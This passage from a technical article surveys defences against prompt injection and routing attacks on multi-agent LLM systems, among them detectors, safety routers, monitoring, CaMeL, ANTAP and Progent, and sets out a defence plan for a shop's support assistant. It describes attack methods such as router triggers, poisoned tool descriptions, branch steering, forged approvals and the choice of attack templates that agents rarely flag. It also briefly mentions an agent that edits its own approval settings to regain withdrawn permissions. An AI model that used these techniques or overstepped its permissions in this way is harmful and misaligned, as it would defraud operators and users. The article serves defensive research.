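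Lotfi and colleagues' third objection is that researchers have hardly studied how a changed route affects later tool calls and delegation. Published studies of router attacks support this, since they measure model choices, costs and answers. If a trigger moved a refund dispute to a model more likely to call the billing agent, those measurements would not show the resulting calls. *Securing Agentic AI* is a survey of open problems and reports no new experiments, so the size of this risk is unknown.

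### Why a detector can fail on different queries

Liu's comparison shows how badly a benchmark score can predict performance elsewhere. With thresholds set to allow 1% false positives, these were the shares of injected texts that three detectors caught:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

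BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and code, while the other two benchmarks use results from agents' tools. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than the other nine. Horizon-Labs had trained on inputs similar to those an agent receives. Training on a similar input format seems to have helped more than training on the same attacks.

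False positive rates carried over better between the two agent benchmarks. A team could therefore use harmless results from its own logs to reject detectors that raise too many false alarms, then insert attacks into those results to test the remaining detectors. The wording of normal queries also affects the false positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

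In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined a related problem in safety routers, which try to send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. Their main dataset contained 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained routers to predict harmful answers from the text of the request, then tested them on a random sample of requests and, separately, on whole categories left out of training.

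About 86% of the time on the random sample, a request that led to a harmful answer received a higher predicted risk than one that didn't. This fell to 65% on the new categories (chance is 50%).

A safety router is only worth using if it does better than always using the safest single model. Some evaluators pick that model after looking at the test answers, which no operator can do. The table shows the share of harmful answers on new categories, with the safest model picked with and without looking at the test answers.

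| Models available | Safest model, picked with test answers | Safest model, picked with training answers | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router performs worse than the first baseline and slightly better than the second. The two baselines differ by 4 to 11 percentage points here, but by 0.3 to 3 points on random samples. The router's small advantage over the second baseline came mostly from choosing one good model and using it for everything. It sent every request in the new categories to the same model as the second baseline in 82% to 91% of the tests with smaller sets of models, and in three of the five tests with all 44 models.

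The size of the effect is uncertain. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. With two models available, removing the copyright category from the main dataset cut the difference between new categories and random samples from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1.

The same kind of test would suit RerouteGuard. A tester could train it only on gibberish triggers and test it on readable openings, or train it on chat queries and test it on the shop's refund disputes. Zhang and colleagues held back a few triggers from each method, which is closer to testing on a random sample.

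### Recording each choice

Monitoring can find attacks that a filter has never encountered, provided the logs contain enough detail. Lotfi and colleagues note that current monitoring frameworks leave out routing data, although it could reveal rising costs and silent downgrades. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends logs that nobody can alter afterwards, with prompts, retrieved content, tool calls, policy decisions and costs. The shop would also need these routing details:

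| What to record | How it helps an investigation |
|---|---|
| The router's score and threshold | Shows when many queries land just above the threshold |
| The shortlisted specialists, in order | Shows whether a new tool displaced the right one before the final choice |
| The version of every description | Allows the team to repeat the choice with the approved wording |
| The text the supervisor received | Shows which reply came before a change of route |
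| The chosen specialist and the call's inputs | Reveals a correct agent with the wrong account number |

If an LLM supervisor doesn't produce a score, the shop could have it route each task in a sample ten times and record how often it picks each specialist.

The shop may use a third-party agent whose prompts it can't inspect. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector for this situation that needs only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, all of which a network gateway can record. Planted text in a log doesn't prove that the attack worked, since the agent may have read the malicious instruction and ignored it. *DriftNet* (2026) therefore treats attempted and successful injections separately.

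### Alerts on users and tools

Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. Suppose 5,000 customers each send the shop 20 queries a month, and the router normally sends 35% of queries to the strong model. A typical customer would then have seven queries a month sent there. If the shop investigated anyone with 15 or more, it would flag one or two honest customers a month by chance. A customer who added a trigger with a 90% upgrade rate to every query would have about 19 sent to the strong model.

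False alarms would be more common in practice because some customers always ask difficult questions. The alert would also miss a customer who used the trigger on only five queries, since that would raise the expected total from seven to about ten. Shafran and colleagues point out that an attacker could open a new account for every query, which would leave no history to compare. A limit on the total bill would still catch a large attack of this kind, but it wouldn't identify the attacker.

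The shop could apply the same method to tools. Its web-search tool normally receives 40 of 200 tasks, and chance could easily move that number by 11 in either direction, so a jump to 130 would be obvious but a rise to 48 would not. An increase could also have a legitimate cause, such as a postal strike that makes customers ask for news. To check, the shop can repeat the same tasks with the tool's last approved description. If the tool's share falls back to 20%, the new wording caused the increase.

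Each route's share of tasks can stay normal during a serious attack. A companion tool adds an extra call without taking a task from another tool, so the shop also needs to count calls per task. A poisoned description may change only the account that receives a refund. A single misrouted refund among thousands of tasks would not noticeably change any of these totals.

### Checking one choice against a clean rerun

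Catching an attack on a single task requires checking the individual call. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent list plausible next tools along with each action it proposes. If the chosen tool isn't on the list, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for text that could explain the choice. If the tool is on the list, ActGuard checks where the call's inputs came from, because an attacker may leave a plausible tool in place and change an address or a command.

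He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, compare each proposed call with a rerun in which outside content has less influence. The check has three parts:

1. It gives a second copy of the agent the same user request and the same history of calls, so that the copy doesn't drift onto a different plan.
2. It rewrites the tool results to weaken anything that directs the agent's behaviour, while keeping the information the task needs.
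3. It lets the original call run only if the copy proposes a similar one. The match doesn't have to be exact, because language models vary from run to run.

If the shop's supervisor calls the billing agent because of an instruction in a web page, the call should disappear when the rewritten page omits that instruction. *MELON* (2025) describes an earlier method that instead hides the user's request and keeps the outside content, so a call that still appears probably came from that content.

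AttriGuard stopped every attack in its fixed tests, but it lowered success on ordinary tasks by about three percentage points and doubled token use. Adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against the other defences in that test.

He and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the agent's written answer, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. False facts may also be a weakness, because the rewriting tries to preserve information. If it kept the false claim that a carrier needs the customer's card confirmed, the rerun might call the billing agent, as the original run did. The shop should test AttriGuard with both false notices and planted commands.

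Monitoring the agent's own warnings takes fewer resources, but an attacker can suppress them. In Bhatti and Vaddina's data, harm followed in 0.4% of runs where the agent flagged the planted text and 63% of runs where it didn't. An attacker who knew the agent ran on GPT-5.4 could pick the existing attack template that the agent flagged least often. In runs not used to make that choice, this cut the share of attacks the agent flagged from 22.6% to 3.0%.

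All of these signals can arrive too late to prevent harm. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that in an ordinary agent, a wrong tool call becomes visible only after it has run. A daily report can reveal a tool that is slowly taking over tasks, but not in time to stop a refund. For calls that move money, the shop would have to run the check before the billing agent acts and hold any refund that fails the check until a person has reviewed it.

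## Keeping untrusted text out of the routing decision

Untrusted text cannot change an orchestrator's choice if it never reaches the orchestrator, so a system designed to keep it out may not need to recognise attacks, as filters and monitors must. However, tool and agent descriptions, customers' wording and search results also help an orchestrator choose well, so a system that ignores them usually loses some flexibility or completes fewer tasks.

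### Choosing agents by their test results

ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker), a router built by Alsheich and colleagues, chooses between agents without reading their descriptions. The preparation has four steps:

1. Run each of the K agents on N trusted questions with known answers.
2. Record +1 if the agent answers correctly and makes no unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise. The results form a table Y with K rows and N columns.
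3. Turn each question into an embedding, and stack the embeddings as the rows of a table Q.
4. Compute W = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q, where I is the identity matrix and λ = 1.

W holds one row of weights for each agent. The formula is ridge regression, which looks for weights that predict the recorded results from the embeddings, while λ keeps the weights small so that they don't fit accidents of the sample. When a query arrives, the router computes its embedding z and the scores

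s = Wz,

and the agent with the highest score gets the query.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much a message concerns money and one for how much it concerns delivery. If the billing agent's weights were (0.9, −0.2) and the orders agent's were (−0.1, 0.7), a complaint with embedding z = (0.8, 0.3) would score 0.66 for billing and 0.13 for orders. The real system used 1,000 questions from MMLU and embeddings of 768 numbers. Adding an agent requires running it on the same questions and doing one more matrix multiplication.

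Alsheich and colleagues tested ANTAP with four honest agents and one malicious one. They compared it with AutoGen's router, which reads descriptions, and EmbedLLM, which learns from the same test results as ANTAP but uses a different formula. These are the shares of queries that went to the malicious agent:

| Attack | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the description, MMLU | 0.2% | 5.8% | 75.3% |
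| Injection in the description, BIG-Bench Hard | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.3% |
| Agent with a backdoor, MMLU (five versions) | 0.3–2.4% | 12–21% | 73–79% |

Descriptions cannot influence ANTAP because its formula doesn't use them. The size of its lead over AutoGen is less informative, because the malicious agent in the description tests was a dummy that failed every question. ANTAP would have avoided that agent whatever its description said, but it would send some tasks to a malicious agent that performed well on them. EmbedLLM's low rates also suggest that most of the benefit comes from ignoring descriptions rather than from ANTAP's particular formula.

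The AutoGen router ran on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, and its results varied widely. In the paper's tests of different system settings, the malicious agent's description again contained an injection, but AutoGen chose that agent only 19% to 35% of the time. With the default settings the rate was 25%, close to the 20% expected from a random choice among five agents. The paper does not explain why this rate is so much lower than 75.3%.

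The backdoor results call for similar caution. These agents misbehaved when a query contained a trigger, and half of the calibration questions contained it, so ANTAP had already recorded the behaviour it was meant to avoid. When Alsheich and colleagues removed the triggered questions, ANTAP still chose the malicious agent at most 4.6% of the time. But the backdoored model answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 71% for the best honest agent, and this low accuracy could explain why ANTAP rarely chose it. The experiments don't include a capable agent with a trigger that the tester doesn't know about, which is what a careful attacker would submit.

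ANTAP also depends on a trusted benchmark. An agent could recognise public questions and behave well on them, or its owner could change it after the test. The shop would need private questions with verified answers, a test copy of the refund function, and a new test whenever an agent changed.

### Queries can still change ANTAP's choice

A query influences ANTAP through z. To measure this, Alsheich and colleagues sent 176 harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark to a pool of honest agents, some of which refused such requests more often than others. An attack counted as successful if the request reached an agent that complied. The paper gives two sets of results:

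| Where the figures appear | ANTAP | EmbedLLM | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's table | 54.6% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| The paper's text | 64.8% | 69.9% | 94.3% |

The table is probably right, since the next experiment starts from its figures. In either version, more than half of the harmful requests reached an agent that complied, even though the router was not under attack. ANTAP had only 32 examples to learn from in this test.

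In the next experiment, a search with access to the router's scores chose 1 to 16 words to add to each query. Three words raised EmbedLLM's rate from 64% to over 86%, while ANTAP's stayed between 55% and 63% at every length. EmbedLLM's increase was about 61% of the maximum possible, and ANTAP's was at most 19%.

This is encouraging, but a linear formula gives no general protection. The difference between two agents' scores is

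s_i − s_j = (w_i − w_j) · z,

so the attacker only has to move z in one fixed direction. The matrix factorisation router has the same weakness, and searches for triggers easily defeated it. The search against ANTAP used a list of about 3,000 common words and stopped after eight rounds. A tester should repeat it with arbitrary tokens and a larger budget before relying on the 63% ceiling.

### Written rules and trusted metadata

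A developer can also write the routing policy as explicit rules and have a compiler check them. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for this that is already used to select models in production. The paper proposes using the same rules to choose steps in agent workflows and to check tool calls.

A policy in this language starts with signals such as a keyword match, a check of the user's permissions, the request's embedding similarity to sample requests, or a jailbreak classifier. Each signal produces a score, a threshold turns the score into yes or no, and a decision tree uses those answers to pick the route. The language has no loops and no changeable memory, so the compiler can check every possible input. It confirms that each request reaches exactly one outcome, that no higher-priority rule makes another rule unreachable,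 and that every model named in the policy exists.

The compiler can fully analyse permission and keyword signals, and it can analyse embedding signals under certain assumptions about their geometry, but it can only test classifiers on examples. Two embedding signals might also match the same request. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) prevents this by rescaling competing scores so that the highest approaches 1 and the others approach 0. In an exact tie, no signal passes and the request takes the default route, so the default should be safe.

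An injected instruction can't rewrite these rules, because no language model interprets them, but it can still change a signal. If a jailbreak classifier gives a real jailbreak a score of 0.05, as in an example from Chen and colleagues, the system makes the wrong choice and still produces an orderly record of it. Their paper is a proposal with prototypes and reports no attacks. There is no reason to expect a signal that measures a query's difficulty to resist triggers better than an ordinary router.

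Routing rules protect better when their conditions don't depend on the customer's wording. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend routing from instructions the application controls and from metadata it has validated, such as the account tier or the task type declared by the calling code. They also advise writing a mandatory route as a fixed rule. A minimum quality score would not guarantee that the task goes to the strong model, since a cheaper model might also meet it.

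In the shop's assistant, customers could choose "dispute a refund" from a menu, and a rule would send all those queries to the strong model. Customers could pick the item just to get the better model, but the application can first check that the account has an order to dispute. The rule would also send some easy questions to the strong model. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 monthly queries came through this item and the router would have sent 6,000 of them to the strong model anyway. The other 4,000 would cost an extra 4,000 × $0.024 = $96, about a tenth of the normal bill.

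### Planning before reading outside content

Metadata can settle the first route, but a supervisor makes later choices after reading what its specialists return. CaMeL, a 2025 design, has the system plan those choices in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that contains every tool call the task may need.
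2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result as a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, handles anything that requires reading those results, such as writing a summary.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can block a call that would break a data policy.

If a customer asked why a parcel was late, the plan might be to look up the delivery record, search for the carrier's notices and summarise both. A false notice about confirming a payment card could make the summary wrong, but it could not add a call to the billing agent.

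The attacker can still choose between branches already in the plan. If the plan issues a refund when the carrier reports a parcel lost, a false report triggers the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. An attacker can also corrupt a value inside a valid plan, so CaMeL needs data policies, such as one requiring a refund's destination to come from the order record. The planning model trusts the tool descriptions it reads, so a malicious description can get its tool into the plan. *SoK* points out that the model also trusts the user, and some of the shop's customers are attackers.

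### Passing results between agents

Running CaMeL inside every agent does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and planned an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if agents can put results into each other's instructions, a system with two or more agents and one untrusted tool lacks CaMeL's guarantee, even if each agent has it.

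Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two parts: an instruction that cannot depend on any tool's output, and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among specialist agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
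|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. The benchmark's fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether multi-CaMeL would help that model against a stronger attacker. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents crossed between agents in the way just described, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. A known flaw in the interpreter is that it can miss a dependency when an untrusted value decides which branch runs.

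The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result calls for one, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner anticipated. Sometimes a specialist returned data for the wrong dates and the program continued anyway.

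### Restricting which calls can follow which

A less drastic change lets the supervisor keep choosing, but only among permitted sequences of calls. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) represents a multi-agent system as a graph in which a checking step must come before every working step. The check can allow the action, block it or prompt the user to confirm it.

A fixed order alone gives little protection. Control-flow hijacking worked on AutoGen's round-robin orchestrator, which always runs its agents in the same order. The permitted sequence also needs conditions. For example, the shop could require a delivery record for the same order number from the orders agent before the billing agent may issue a refund.

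A signature can prove which agent sent a message, but not that the message is true. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline with a research agent, a validator and an executor that acts only on a signed, single-use approval. If the research agent retrieves a document containing a forged approval, even an uncompromised validator may accept it and sign, so the executor also checks each action against a separate, manually written list of permissions.

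Another option is to withdraw dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) calls this a fence. After the shop's web-search tool returned a page, the assistant could not issue refunds until a new session began. A customer who asked about carrier delays and then wanted a refund would have to start a new session or wait for staff. The fence must also cover anything that could restore the agent's access to the withdrawn tools. In one of the paper's cases, withdrawing approval for a command did not help, because the agent could still edit the settings file that granted approval.

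### Limiting what a misrouted task can do

The remaining defences limit the damage when a task goes to the wrong place. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For example, a rule can allow a messaging tool to write to only one person.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, then compares the new rules with the old ones. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. Planted text may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't expand the agent's permissions without that approval.

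On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. Progent also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against a coordinator with six specialist agents.

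*SecureClaw* (2026) compared Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |

*AgentSys* (2026) also measured CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini and found a completion rate of 30% and more than twice the token use of Progent. CaMeL's losses would probably be smaller with a current model, given the trend in Peters-Gill and colleagues' results. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent, although *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that someone must list the allowed and blocked values for it.

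Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. ToolHijacker produces this kind of tool. A rule that allows "the parcel-tracking tool" helps only if the system can already identify the genuine one. Lotfi and colleagues point out that privileges also fail to prevent harm from combinations of permitted actions. An agent that may read customer records and may also send emails can leak the records without breaking either rule.

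### Approving and pinning descriptions

Pinning means storing the approved text of a description and refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. According to *MCP-38*, current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes scanners such as MCP-Scan, which can enforce pinning and check descriptions for hidden instructions. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that suppliers sign each definition and give it a version number, so that any change requires new approval.

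Pinning can't help if the description was already misleading when the shop approved it. It also doesn't cover the code behind the description. Lotfi and colleagues report that the postmark-mcp email package behaved properly for fifteen releases before its publisher added one line that copied every outgoing email to an attacker. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that a signature proves who published a release, and that signature is just as valid when the release contains a hidden routine. The shop should also pin the software version and run the tool where it can reach only the addresses it needs.

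If an action can't be undone, a person can confirm the call before it runs. The confirmation request should show the exact inputs and where they came from, because "Issue refund?" looks equally reasonable for the right account and the wrong one. A customer can't be the only person to confirm their own refund, so the shop would need a member of staff to confirm large ones.

### Four defences on a six-agent system

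*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured several of these defences together in a system that analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialists. The paper tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. Among the attacks aimed directly at routing, poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time, attempts to make the orchestrator pick the wrong agent 32%, and attempts to redirect delegated work 26%.

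| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Alerts on unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
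| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper reports an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the columns by the number of attack types in each reproduces the first figure but gives 3.2% for the second, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that the defences worked better together.

The result for signed messages is harder to accept. Paul and Nandy say signing cut the figure from 31% to 2.8% because attackers could not forge signatures. But in one of these attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it could presumably sign. A team that adopts signing should test this case separately rather than assume the same reduction.

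Limiting tool access by role stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. An agent can approve something it shouldn't while using only the tools it's allowed to use.

The attack texts were fixed and the models date from 2024, so the rates don't show how well the defences would work against an adaptive attacker on a current system. The classifier that checks text between agents also wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate inputs. If each of the 15 messages in a typical task were independently flagged at that rate, about 30% of ordinary tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

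### A defence plan for the support assistant

The shop should start with controls that are cheap and still work when the supervisor has been fooled, and leave larger redesigns until later.

1. **Restrict the billing agent.** Its own code should allow refunds only to the original payment method, only up to the price of the order, and only after it has fetched the delivery record itself. Staff should confirm large refunds. To test this, the shop can send bad requests straight to the billing agent, as if every task had been misrouted. In the earlier example of the false carrier notice, 60 of 200 tasks reached billing and 12 caused an unauthorised change. This step should bring the 12 to zero even if the 60 stay the same.
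2. **Control the descriptions.** With only four specialists, the shop can write all the descriptions itself from facts it has checked. It should pin them, along with the version of any outside tool. The test is to change a sentence on the tool's server and confirm that the supervisor still receives the approved text.
3. **Fix the routes that matter most.** Refund disputes should go to the strong model because of the menu item and the account's records, whatever the message says. The ordinary router can handle the rest, with a limit on how many strong-model answers each account can receive in a month, since a trigger in the query can still raise the router's score.
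4. **Add a fence after web searches.** Once the assistant has read an outside page, it should lose the power to change anything in a customer's account for the rest of the session. The shop should count how many honest customers this interrupts.
5. **Try planning first.** This becomes worthwhile if the assistant gains more powers or reads more outside content. The shop should run its own ordinary tasks through both designs, because a loss of 13 percentage points could outweigh the benefit. Messages between agents need separate fields for instructions and data.
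6. **Consider routing by test results.** ANTAP suits a company that chooses among many outside agents with overlapping abilities. The shop's four specialists do different jobs, so steps 1 and 2 give it most of the same protection without the work of building a private benchmark.

Steps 4 and 5 can be tested more strictly than a filter can. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence whose router reads only trusted input, and proves that planted text cannot change which actions the agent may take, provided the system labels its sources correctly. The shop can check for the same property by saving the list of permitted calls for 200 tasks, rerunning the tasks with hostile text planted in the search results, and comparing the two lists. One successful attack in 200 would give a filter a 0.5% attack success rate, but here a single call that appears only on the second list means that untrusted text is still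 reaching the decision. The shop should find out how before it releases the system.
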